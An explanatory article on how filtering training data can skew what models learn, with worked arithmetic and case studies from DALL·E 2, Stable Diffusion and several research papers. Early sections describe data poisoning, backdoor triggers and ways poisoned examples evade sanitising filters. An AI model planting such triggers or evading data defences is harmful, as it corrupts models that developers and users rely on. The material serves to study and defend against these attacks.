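# Side effects of filtering training data: how removing examples can teach a model something unintended

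## What data filters do and what counts as a side effect

Filtering training data means choosing which examples to leave out before training a machine-learning model. In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) ran an automatic error detector over 8,524 Russian sentences, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and deleted the 1,567 whose labels looked wrong. Most of the deleted sentences, 1,289, came from the smaller "unacceptable" class. A model trained on the remaining sentences scored 0.63 on new ones, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on the full set.

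A data filter is any procedure that decides which examples stay out of training, splitting a dataset into a kept set and a removed set. The security literature calls the filter a sanitiser and filtering data sanitising. Developers use filters to remove examples that they suspect an attacker planted, or that are dangerous, private, badly written, wrongly labelled or copied from the tests they will later use to grade the model. The lower score on the Russian sentences could have come from which sentences the filter removed, or simply from the model having fewer of them to learn from, and telling these explanations apart takes some care.

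### How a model learns, and how bad examples do their work

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how a defence against one risk in machine learning can worsen another, gives the standard account of training. For each example, a program computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. The program then changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this until further changes stop helping. In a language model, the answer is a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

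Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, so what a model learns from one example depends on the others. Once a model has been trained on all the data until no small change to its parameters lowers this loss, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. The examples a filter would keep pull in one direction, and those it would remove pull equally hard in the opposite direction. If training then continues without the removed examples, the parameters move in the direction the kept examples pull. The model changes little if the removed examples were a fair sample of the whole, because both pulls were close to zero, but it can change noticeably if they had something in common.

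Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, uses very large collections of text. Fine-tuning covers the later, smaller stages that shape behaviour, such as answering questions politely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then added an intermediate stage, called annealing or midtraining, on another 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. Developers can filter the data at any of these stages, and filtering at one stage doesn't change the data used in the others.

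Many bad examples get into a dataset by accident, but poisoned examples are planted by someone, or built in an experiment, to give the model an unwanted behaviour. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a program that learns from past mail to tell spam from legitimate messages. The researchers sent it junk messages full of everyday words, which SpamBayes learned to treat as signs of spam. When attack messages made up 1% of its training mail, it misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

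Unlike that kind of damage, which shows up in ordinary use, a backdoor stays hidden. The attacker adds examples that share some feature, called the trigger, and pairs each of them with a wrong answer. The trigger can be a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a text. The trained model gives the wrong answer whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally, so a tester who never tries the trigger won't notice anything wrong.

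### How the main kinds of filter decide

Most filters give every example a score, set a threshold and discard whatever lies beyond it. They differ in what goes into the score.

One family of filters measures how unusual an example is. According to eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a poisoned example must differ from the rest of the data to influence the model. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) define several such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The simplest takes an example's features (a list of numbers x) and its label, computes the average μ of all examples with that label, and scores the example by its distance from the average, ‖x − μ‖. A variant called the slab filter counts only distance along the line that joins the averages of the two classes, assuming that other directions are irrelevant to the decision. Another filter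 uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. These filters often remove a fixed share of the examples, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Koh and colleagues give the most unusual 5% of each class as an example, and *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) illustrates the distance and slab filters with a threshold that removes 30% of the data.

Developers can also use training loss as the score, by training a model on all the data and discarding the examples it fits badly. Confident Learning, the error detector in the Russian experiment, is a related method. It trains a model on three quarters of the data, predicts labels for the remaining quarter, and repeats this until every example has a prediction. It then flags examples for which the model is confident enough of a different label. This catches wrong labels, but it also catches correct labels on difficult or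 rare examples, and developers can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

Singular-value methods look for a direction in the data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) trains a network on all the data and collects its internal representations, the numbers into which the network turns each input. Within each class, singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, finds the direction v along which the representations vary most. An example with representation h gets the score ((h − h̄)·v)², where h̄ is the class average. Squaring gives high scores to examples far from the average along v in either direction. The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this can work because all the poisoned examples share one trigger, and that shared feature creates a dominant direction. Koh and colleagues describe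 a filter that uses the same algebra but assumes that clean data lie close to the few main directions, so it flags examples that deviate from them.

Reject On Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues proposed as a defence against their own attack, filters examples by their measured effect on the model rather than by their appearance. For each incoming email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing pool, trained SpamBayes on the 20 with and without the new email, and compared the errors on the 50. They repeated this over five draws and rejected the email if the average damage was large. Each message of the vocabulary attack reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold in between caught every attack message and nothing else. The test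 included only 120 ordinary spam messages. The method also failed against emails aimed at one specific future message, because their harm may not show up on the validation set. It requires validation data that the defender can trust and ten short training runs per email, which is infeasible for a large language model. Newer work estimates influence instead of measuring it by retraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removes the pieces of bad career advice with the highest estimated influence on a model's wider misbehaviour.

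Word-list filters need only the raw text. To keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of their models, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. It caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch (its recall). Depending on the test set, between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch (its precision). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to filter out text about AI systems. That filter was also built to favor recall over precision, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

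A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of good and bad material, then scores each new document. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on 198,184 documents and, in one version of their pipeline, used it to recheck documents that the word list had flagged. Classifiers range from fastText, which learns from words and short word sequences and needs very little compute, to fine-tuned language models that take context into account.

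Finally, a large language model can judge each document against a written description of what to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared such a judge with cheaper filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The judge did best on test documents, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. The two-step filter was supposed to lower the trained model's score on questions about such weapons, but slightly raised it, which suggests that a filter's test score is weak evidence of how it will affect a model. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which a language model wrote, were unlike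 real web pages.

A common compromise is to have the judge label a sample, then use those labels to train a classifier that takes little compute to run. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this for medical text, using a language model to label 50,000 web documents and training a simple statistical classifier to reproduce the labels across the corpus.

### Where to set the threshold

When bad examples are rare, a filter that seems accurate can still remove mostly good ones. In a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, 1% of which are bad, a filter that catches 95% of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones removes 9,500 of the 10,000 bad examples and 49,500 of the 990,000 good ones. About 84% of the 59,000 removed examples are good.

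A filter can remove mostly good examples when bad ones are rare. If a share p of the data is bad, and the filter flags a share r of the bad examples and a share f of the good ones, then good examples make up (1 − p)f / (pr + (1 − p)f) of the removed set. When p is small, even a small f can make this fraction large. A stricter threshold would lower f, but it would also lower r. If the filter flagged only 0.5% of the good examples and 70% of the bad, false removals would fall to 4,950, but 3,000 bad examples would stay in the data instead of 500.

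Real filters behave much like this. Glarou and Jaggi used their medical classifier at two thresholds. They filtered with the loose one, which caught 99% of medical documents with a precision of 0.45, because a model can learn a good deal from a few leftover documents. The strict one had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51. They used it to choose documents for training the model *against* medicine, where a wrongly chosen document does direct harm.

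Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, checked removals by hand in collections of mathematics problems that were filtered to delete copies of test questions. With a loose threshold for similarity of meaning, 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems that resembled a test question. On collections not used for tuning, that threshold found 99% of the known copies with 16% precision, the same precision as in the arithmetic above. A stricter threshold found 63% of the copies with 82% precision. A rule that relied largely on a language model's judgments found 98% with 98% precision, so improving the score helped more than adjusting the threshold.

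Most filters remove whole documents, so they can remove good material even when they flag a document correctly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), only half of the tokens in documents that a classifier marked as medical were themselves medical.

### Misses, false removals and side effects

A filter makes a miss when it keeps a bad example and a false removal when it takes out a good one. Anyone with correct labels can count both errors without training a model. A side effect is an unintended change in what the model learns, caused by removing data, and finding one requires training models and comparing them.

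The cleanest comparison uses three training runs with the same settings: one on all the data, one on the examples the filter keeps, and one on what remains after deleting the same number of examples at random. Comparing the filtered run with the full run shows whether anything changed, but it mixes the effect of having less data with the effect of losing those particular examples. The random run isolates the effect of having less data, so dataset size cannot explain a difference between the filtered run and the random run. Shevchenko and Bruches made this comparison on three Russian datasets. The F1 scores below, averaged over the classes, are for the Confident Learning filter.

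| Dataset | Removed | All data | Kept set | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum messages, sorted by emotion | 1,841 of 49,123 | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Acceptable and unacceptable sentences | 1,567 of 8,524 | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| Sentence pairs, does one imply the other | 829 of 2,337 | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |

Random deletion lowered the score on the acceptability sentences more than the filter did. Losing 1,567 examples is therefore enough to explain the drop, which is not evidence that the filter chose badly. However, the random deletion used a single random selection, and another might have changed the score by as much as the gap between the two runs. An average over both classes can also hide a change that affects them differently. If the filter removed mostly "unacceptable" sentences, the model may have become more lenient, and only separate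 scores for each class would show it.

Another way to rule out dataset size as an explanation is to refill the dataset after filtering. Chen and colleagues drew their weapons-free set from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one, and *Alignment Pretraining* replaced removed documents with random ones from the kept set. A drawback of refilling from the kept set is that some documents appear more than once.

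Comparing a filter with random deletion can mislead if the two remove different amounts of data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, filtered 1,000 chat examples with a language model that read each one alongside a forecast of the bad behaviour the data might cause. Of the four treatments compared on multiple-choice tests, their filter added the least misalignment (behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend) in all four models, with one tie, and random deletion of half the data added the most in three. The filter had mixed results against random deletion of the same number of examples.

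The filtered run also differs from the random run in the way the developer intended, because it has fewer bad examples. In the worked example, deleting 59,000 examples at random would remove about 590 bad ones and leave 9,410, while the filter leaves 500. A difference between the two resulting models may therefore be the filter's intended effect. To find a side effect, researchers have to measure something the filter was not meant to change. They also have to repeat the runs, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

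The 500 missed examples are not a side effect of filtering, because they were already in the full dataset. Filters can miss many bad examples. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) sent web pages with injected comments through a standard cleaning pipeline, and 28.8% of them got past its first, rule-based stage. Misses can be fixed with a better detector, but even a perfect detector, which misses nothing and removes nothing good, can cause a side effect, because removing 10,000 bad examples still changes the mixture the model learns from. Researchers who planted the bad examples themselves can check which problem they have by deleting the missed ones by hand, training again and seeing whether the unwanted behaviour goes away.

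### Ways in which exclusion changes learning

Removing examples changes the proportions of what remains. A filter for sexual images may remove more pictures of women than of men, and an image generator trained on the rest will then draw women less often. Filtering can also strengthen the association between two things. If a filter happens to delete most of the texts that mention one without the other, the remaining texts mainly mention them together, and the model learns to predict one from the other.

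False removals matter most when they are concentrated in one kind of example. Every large dataset has a long tail, meaning the many kinds of example that each occur only a few times, and a filter can give a rare dialect the same abnormal score as an attack. A model may lose a skill if the filter removes fifty of the sixty examples that teach it, even though removing fifty thousand of a million similar examples may go unnoticed. If the filter bases its definition of normal on the uncleaned data, enough bad examples can shift that definition, and an attacker who knows the scoring rule can design examples to evade it.

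Filtering can have side effects even when it removes only the examples it was meant to remove. A model trained without examples of abuse or fraud may fail to recognise them, and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, raises the same possibility for misinformation. Dangerous and useful knowledge also overlap, so filtering out dangerous knowledge may weaken a model's useful knowledge.

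A model can learn a trait even after every visible example of it has been removed, if it picks the trait up from material where no reader would notice it. This is a limit on what removal can achieve, not a side effect of it. Removal does cause harm when the removed examples had been diluting or contradicting others that stayed, because an example that did little in the full set may then do damage. A developer may also have to delete data after training, when a person withdraws it. That means retraining the model or altering the finished one, and altering it can disturb knowledge that nobody asked to delete.

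## How removing examples changes the proportions and links in what remains

Filters rarely remove every kind of example at the same rate. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter keeps 800 of the women and 950 of the men. The share of women falls from 50% to 46%. A generative model trained on the filtered collection will tend to reproduce the new share.

To write this generally, let p(x) be the share of example x in the original data and k(x) the probability that the filter keeps it. The model then trains on the distribution

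q(x) = p(x)k(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x)k(x) over all examples, or the fraction of the data that survives. Adding up q(x) over a group A gives p(A)k_A / Z, where k_A is the average keep rate in that group. Dividing by the same expression for a group B gives the new ratio between them:

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × k_A/k_B

For the photographs this is 1 × 0.80/0.95, or about 84 women for every 100 men. Z cancels out, so the total amount removed doesn't determine how far the ratio moves. A filter that discards half of every group changes no ratios, while one that discards 1% of the data can remove all of a group that made up 1% of it.

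This matters only if models respond to shares and not just to counts. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image generator on datasets with different numbers of unsafe (violent, sexual or otherwise harmful) images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which tried to elicit such images. With 96,000 unsafe images among 7.94 million, 20.6% of the outputs were unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a dataset of one million, the rate was 26.2%. When the researchers shrank the dataset to one million but kept the original share of 1.2%, the rate was 21.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the first result. The pattern did not hold for a dataset of 100,000 images, where the same share gave 23.5%, probably because training on so few images produces a worse model in general.

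### How a filter creates a link between two things

A filter can also make two unrelated things look related. If "beach" and "woman" each occur in half of 100 images, independently of each other, and a filter removes only 60% of the images with both, then "woman" occurs in 10 of the 35 remaining "beach" images but in 25 of the 50 images without "beach".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, beach | 25 | 10 |
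| Woman, elsewhere | 25 | 25 |
| No woman, beach | 25 | 25 |
| No woman, elsewhere | 25 | 25 |

The share of beach images with women falls from 50% to about 29% (10 of 35), while the share in all other images stays at 50%. A model trained on the remaining 85 images learns to associate beaches with men, an association that the original data did not contain. Someone who checked only the overall share of women would see it fall from 50% to 41% and might not suspect how uneven the loss was.

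This is a form of selection bias called Berkson's paradox. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, pointed out in 1946 that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can look related in hospital records, because either of them can bring a person to hospital.

The odds ratio shows when a filter has this effect. It is the number of images with both features times the number with neither, divided by the number with only the first feature times the number with only the second. It equals 1 when the features are independent. Filtering multiplies it by the same combination of keep rates, here 0.4 × 1 / (1 × 1) = 0.4. If a filter instead removed 20% of all images with women and, separately, 30% of all beach images, the combination would be (0.8 × 0.7) × 1 / (0.8 × 0.7) = 1. Both features would become rarer, but no link would appear between them. The link comes from filters that react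 to combinations of features. A filter for sexual images is probably such a filter, because it reacts to people in certain clothes and settings. It would create the same link even if every image it removed broke the rules.

### The DALL·E 2 experiment

In 2022 OpenAI described such an effect in the training data of DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. For each category, its staff wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained a classifier, which they then improved in two ways. To reduce false alarms, they set the threshold so that the classifier caught nearly every bad image, and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find bad images that the classifier missed,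 they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which bad images those versions tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled images for similar ones.

OpenAI also chose a final filter threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

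To test the filters, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

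The classifiers used only the images, so staff could measure how filtering changed the data by counting chosen words in the captions before and after. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent, and "man" 6% less frequent.

Under the selection formula, filtering multiplied the ratio of "woman" to "man" by 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would now account for 47.8% of their combined uses. That shift alone seems far too small to turn a mixed group of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. Perhaps the filter removed women much more heavily in some settings than in others, as in the beach example, which the average over all captions wouldn't show. Or perhaps the model exaggerated a modest imbalance, as generative models sometimes do. OpenAI published neither caption counts by setting nor the number of men and women among the generated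 executives, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. It also reported no comparison with random deletion, though losing 5% of such a large dataset is unlikely to matter by itself.

### Why filters remove groups at different rates

OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women.

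Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that kind of bias in three widely used detectors of "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. They tested the detectors on 11,106 harmless images in which people had recorded the apparent gender of everyone shown. A detector from LAION, a non-profit that compiles open image datasets, wrongly flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.66% of the images of men. On a second dataset, it wrongly flagged 5.1% and 0.8%, and it wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the detector highlighted women's faces, in one case next to a man who was showing much more skin. Filtering the first dataset with this detector would cut women's share from 36% to 32%, even though all the removed images would be harmless. The other two detectors showed the same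 bias, but with smaller gaps between women and men.

Other filters skew the data in other directions. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb tested newer moderation models that give a written reason for each decision, and found that two were stricter with images of men. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined a LAION model that scores images for beauty. Researchers often fine-tune image generators on images that score at least 6.5, about 625,000 of the 1.2 billion that score at least 4.5. Captions that mention women turned up in this top group more often than chance would predict, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people turned up less often. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of k_A/Z in the notation above. It measures how much more or less often a group's images reached the top group than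 the average image did, but not how large the group is. Only nine captions in the top group matched the search for "transgender".

Even a filter meant to reduce gender bias can increase it. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), researchers removed the 100 training examples that a tool ranked as the likeliest sources of bias, then retrained the language model Llama-3-8B. When the tool was Ada3, which compares texts by their general meaning, the gap between genders in the model's true positive rate (the share of real cases it recognises) was larger than without filtering. The researchers think that Ada3 failed to separate biased examples from harmless ones because it focuses on what a text is about. Filtering with their own ranking method reduced the gap.

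### Restoring the proportions with weights

OpenAI repaired its dataset by reweighting the remaining images, without putting any back. Its illustration starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos and a filter that removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, which leaves one dog for every two cats. Multiplying the loss on every dog photo by 2 during training has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance. More generally, let p(x) be the original distribution and k(x) the probability that the filter keeps example x. If the filter keeps some examples of every kind, weighting each kept example by 1/k(x) in principle restores the original distribution, because p(x)k(x) × 1/k(x) = p(x).

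In practice, a classifier with a threshold either keeps an image or removes it, so k(x) is 1 for every image in the kept set. All the weights would be equal and nothing would change. The useful quantity is the keep rate among images *similar* to x, which the company estimated as follows:

1. Draw images in equal numbers from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to guess which of the two datasets an image came from.
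3. For each image in the kept set, take the classifier's probability that it came from the unfiltered data, and divide it by the probability that it came from the filtered data.
4. Multiply the loss on that image by the result during training.

With equal draws, the correct answer in step 2 is P(unfiltered|x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The weight P(unfiltered|x)/P(filtered|x) is then p(x)/q(x), which equals Z/k(x), where Z is the same for every image. An image with P(unfiltered|x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so each dog photo gets a weight of 1.5. Each cat photo gets 0.75, so a dog photo counts twice as much as a cat photo, as required.

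The classifier has to be weak for this to work. A powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule, and would then give every kept image the same weight, for the reason above. OpenAI used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an image's features. The features came from a small version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The aim was a classifier that could detect the broad categories a filter affects but could not confidently predict whether the filter would remove any particular image.

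After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where filtering had caused problems. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and most of the other words that staff checked also moved back towards their original frequencies. These figures are indirect evidence about the model's images because they describe the weighted training data. The method also aims only to match the unfiltered data, and the unfiltered model already drew more male than female executives.

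Weights can only multiply the examples that remain after filtering. If the filter had removed every picture of a woman on a beach, extra weight on pictures of women in other places could bring women's overall share back to half, but the beach pictures would still show only men. Weights can also restore a proportion without restoring variety. In the example where 40% of the pictures of women on beaches remain, a weight of 2.5 makes half of the beach images show women again. But if the remaining pictures all show women in winter coats, the model will learn that women wear coats on the beach.

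Large weights also make training noisy. Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 cat photos but only 10 of 1,000 dog photos, so each remaining dog photo needs a weight of 100. If the model trains on random batches of 100 photos, more than a third of the batches will contain no dogs. In a batch with one dog, that photo has about half of the total weight, and in a batch with two, they have about two thirds. The model's parameters therefore swing back and forth, because some updates include no dogs and others depend heavily on one or two dog photos. A standard measure of the information lost is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w stands for the weights. Here it is 2,000² / 101,000, or about 40, which means the 1,010 weighted photos carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones.

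Heavy weights may also make the model more likely to copy training images. OpenAI found that every training image that its earlier models reproduced exactly had many near-duplicates in the data, and giving an image a weight of 100 is similar to including it 100 times. Reweighting may also make the model less safe, because the highest weights go to images that resemble the removed ones, including any bad images that the filter missed. OpenAI did not report measuring whether reweighting brought back some of the explicit material.

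Removing many examples can be harmless, or even helpful, if they are redundant. When OpenAI deleted near-duplicates from the same dataset, it removed almost a quarter of the images, about five times as many as the safety filters had. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset, and in a test with 50,000 prompts that model never reproduced a training image.

### Looser filters in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion

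A more selective filter leaves less bias to correct. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, by the company's account, reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card gives no figures for either effect. It also reports that when a prompt leaves the person unspecified, DALL·E 3 tends to generate people who look White, female and young, a bias similar to DALL·E 2's. A model can therefore generate many women overall but still produce men for a prompt such as "a ceo".

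Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, the second version of its freely downloadable image generator, released in November 2022. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornographic ones, Fortune (2022) reported. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered the data using the LAION detector with a threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leu and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.7 when they found that the detector flagged 18.5% of harmless images of women. A threshold of 0.1 flags everything that 0.7 flags and more, so it would have wrongly flagged at least 18.5% of those images.

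Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, while architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. The selection formula predicts such a shift, since removing images of people gives scenes without them a larger share of the data, although the company credited the improvement to a more diverse dataset. For version 2.1, it raised the threshold to 0.98, so the filter removed only images the detector flagged with near certainty, and trained the existing model further. It reported better anatomy and hands.

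This is a company's description of its own product, and it isn't a controlled comparison. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, and version 2.1 had more training as well as a looser filter. Still, the encoder did not change between versions 2 and 2.1, and the results moved in the expected direction.

The filter also seems to have achieved its purpose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people who made sexual images found version 2.0 unhelpful, and finds a strong association between filtering and reduced use for such images across three generations of the model. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used prompts likely to produce unsafe images and found that, on average, 20.9% of version 1.5's images were unsafe, compared with 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for the later Stable Diffusion XL. Gender bias grew over the same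 period. Version 1.5 drew only one gender for two of the ten occupations tested, and XL did so for eight.

The comparison between XL and version 1.5 isn't enough to establish that the DALL·E 2 effect occurred on a larger scale. XL's image network had about three times as many parameters, and Stability AI didn't disclose how it had filtered the data. Wu and colleagues guess that the company removed unsafe images again, whereas *Video Deepfake Abuse* concludes that it appears to have gone back to training on them. If *Video Deepfake Abuse* is right, stricter filtering can't explain why XL was more biased than version 1.5.

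### Controlled measurements from 2025 and 2026

Friedrich and colleagues ran a controlled comparison and found that removing all 96,000 flagged images from their 7.94 million lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. The standard scores for realism and for agreement with the prompt barely changed. The main realism measure, where lower is better, went from 27.9 to 28.1. This is good evidence that a filter can remove a small unsafe portion with little loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the researchers removed only 1.2% of the data. Even if half of all the images had shown women, and every removed image had been one of those, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to 49.4%. A small group concentrated among the removed images could still have suffered without much change in the overall quality scores.

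*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) looked for such changes. Developers can remove all pictures of children from the training data to make abuse images harder to generate. The researchers trained models with and without such a filter on two datasets. A general measure of image quality changed significantly in only two comparisons. They then generated 50 images each for "woman", "mother" and "playground" and asked people to judge them. On both datasets, the filtered models drew mothers who looked older. This is the beach example in a real dataset: young mothers often appear with their children, so the mothers who remain after filtering are probably older. On LAION-Face, where every image contains a face, the filtered model also drew women and mothers in a less photographic style and had more difficulty with playgrounds. The other dataset,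 CC3M, kept enough playgrounds because more than half of its images show no people.

When the researchers repeated the test with detectors that made fewer false removals, the side effects changed but did not disappear. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. New problems appeared on CC3M, where fewer of the images generated for "playground" showed a playground and mothers looked more stylised. The researchers expect larger datasets to make the affected subjects easier to draw again, but not to correct how they look, because a difference in removal rates skews the remaining images however large the dataset is.

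The largest loss in these experiments came from a filter for technical quality. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two early image-generation models with the same design, trained for the same number of steps, one on 1.18 billion images and the other on the 43% of them that passed an extra filter. The filter set limits on size, shape, brightness, colour saturation and visible watermarks, and required a minimum "natural score". On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match detailed descriptions, the unfiltered model scored 82.42 and the filtered model 82.41. But the score for writing legible text inside an image fell from 0.524 for the unfiltered model to 0.118 for the filtered one.

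The developers didn't train a third model on a random 43%, so dataset size could still be the cause. This is unlikely, because 513 million images remained and a general shortage of data should have hurt the other test too. More probably, posters, screenshots and scanned pages, which are often very bright or strongly coloured, failed the filter more often than ordinary photographs. The report doesn't include a count of the removed images that contained text. For the final model, the developers dropped the extra filter and described flaws such as watermarks and blur in the captions instead.

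## When a filter mistakes rare or minority material for bad material

Many filters remove examples for being unusual, so they can also remove correct examples of rare things. Suppose a class has 1,000 training images, 980 of a common kind and 20 of a rare kind, and a filter looks at a single feature. The feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in the common images and equals 4 in the rare ones, so the class average is 0.08. If the filter removes the 5% of images farthest from the average, it removes all 20 rare images but only 30 of the common ones, or about 3%.

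Filters based on predictions make the same mistake. Confident Learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. If the dataset has only one photo of a penguin, that model has trained on no penguins and may confidently classify it as a seal, so the correct label "bird" looks like an error. A filter based on influence can also single out the penguin photo, because a photo of a rare subject changes the model more than one of thousands of sparrow photos does. A filter that rejects only harmful influence should keep the photo, but it can measure the photo's benefit only if the validation data include other penguins.

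### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

A better detector might seem to be the answer. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some rare examples no detector can be good enough, because a single example doesn't carry the information needed to judge its worth. The argument relies on a precise definition of memorisation. Let S be a dataset, i one of its examples, with input x and label y, and h the trained model. Then

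mem(i) = Pr[h(x) = y when h trains on S] − Pr[h(x) = y when h trains on S without i]

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the parameters' starting values. If 95% of models trained on the penguin photo call it a bird, and 15% of models trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.80. A typical sparrow photo scores close to 0, because models recognise it whether or not they trained on it. Memorisation in this sense concerns only the label, so a model can memorise an example without being able to reproduce it.

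The second term measures how well a model does on an example it has not seen, which Confident Learning also estimates. Such a filter is therefore likely to flag the labels of examples with high memorisation scores as possible errors.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of example. Photos of birds, for instance, show different species from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, and a model tends to do badly on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it. In a dataset of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of all photos in the world and will keep appearing when people use the model. Others are so rare that they will almost never appear again.

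Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photos. Among all the photos in the world, 1,000 kinds each make up one photo in 10,000, another 100,000 kinds each make up one in a million, and the rest are common. On average, 368 of the 1,000 kinds and 990 of the 100,000 kinds will appear in the dataset exactly once, and nobody can tell from one of these photos which group it belongs to. A filter that removes all 1,358 mostly removes photos that hardly matter, since the 990 very rare kinds together make up only 0.1% of future photos. But the other 368 kinds make up 3.7%, and the model loses its only example of each.

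Feldman's main theorem puts a price on every one-off example that a model fails to fit. The price is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E averages over kinds. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is an average of α weighted by that chance. In the example above, τ is about 0.28/n. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, a long-tailed pattern in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these one-off examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

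The theorem covers any learning method, including filtering followed by training. If the filter removes one-off examples and the model then gets them wrong, the same loss of accuracy follows.

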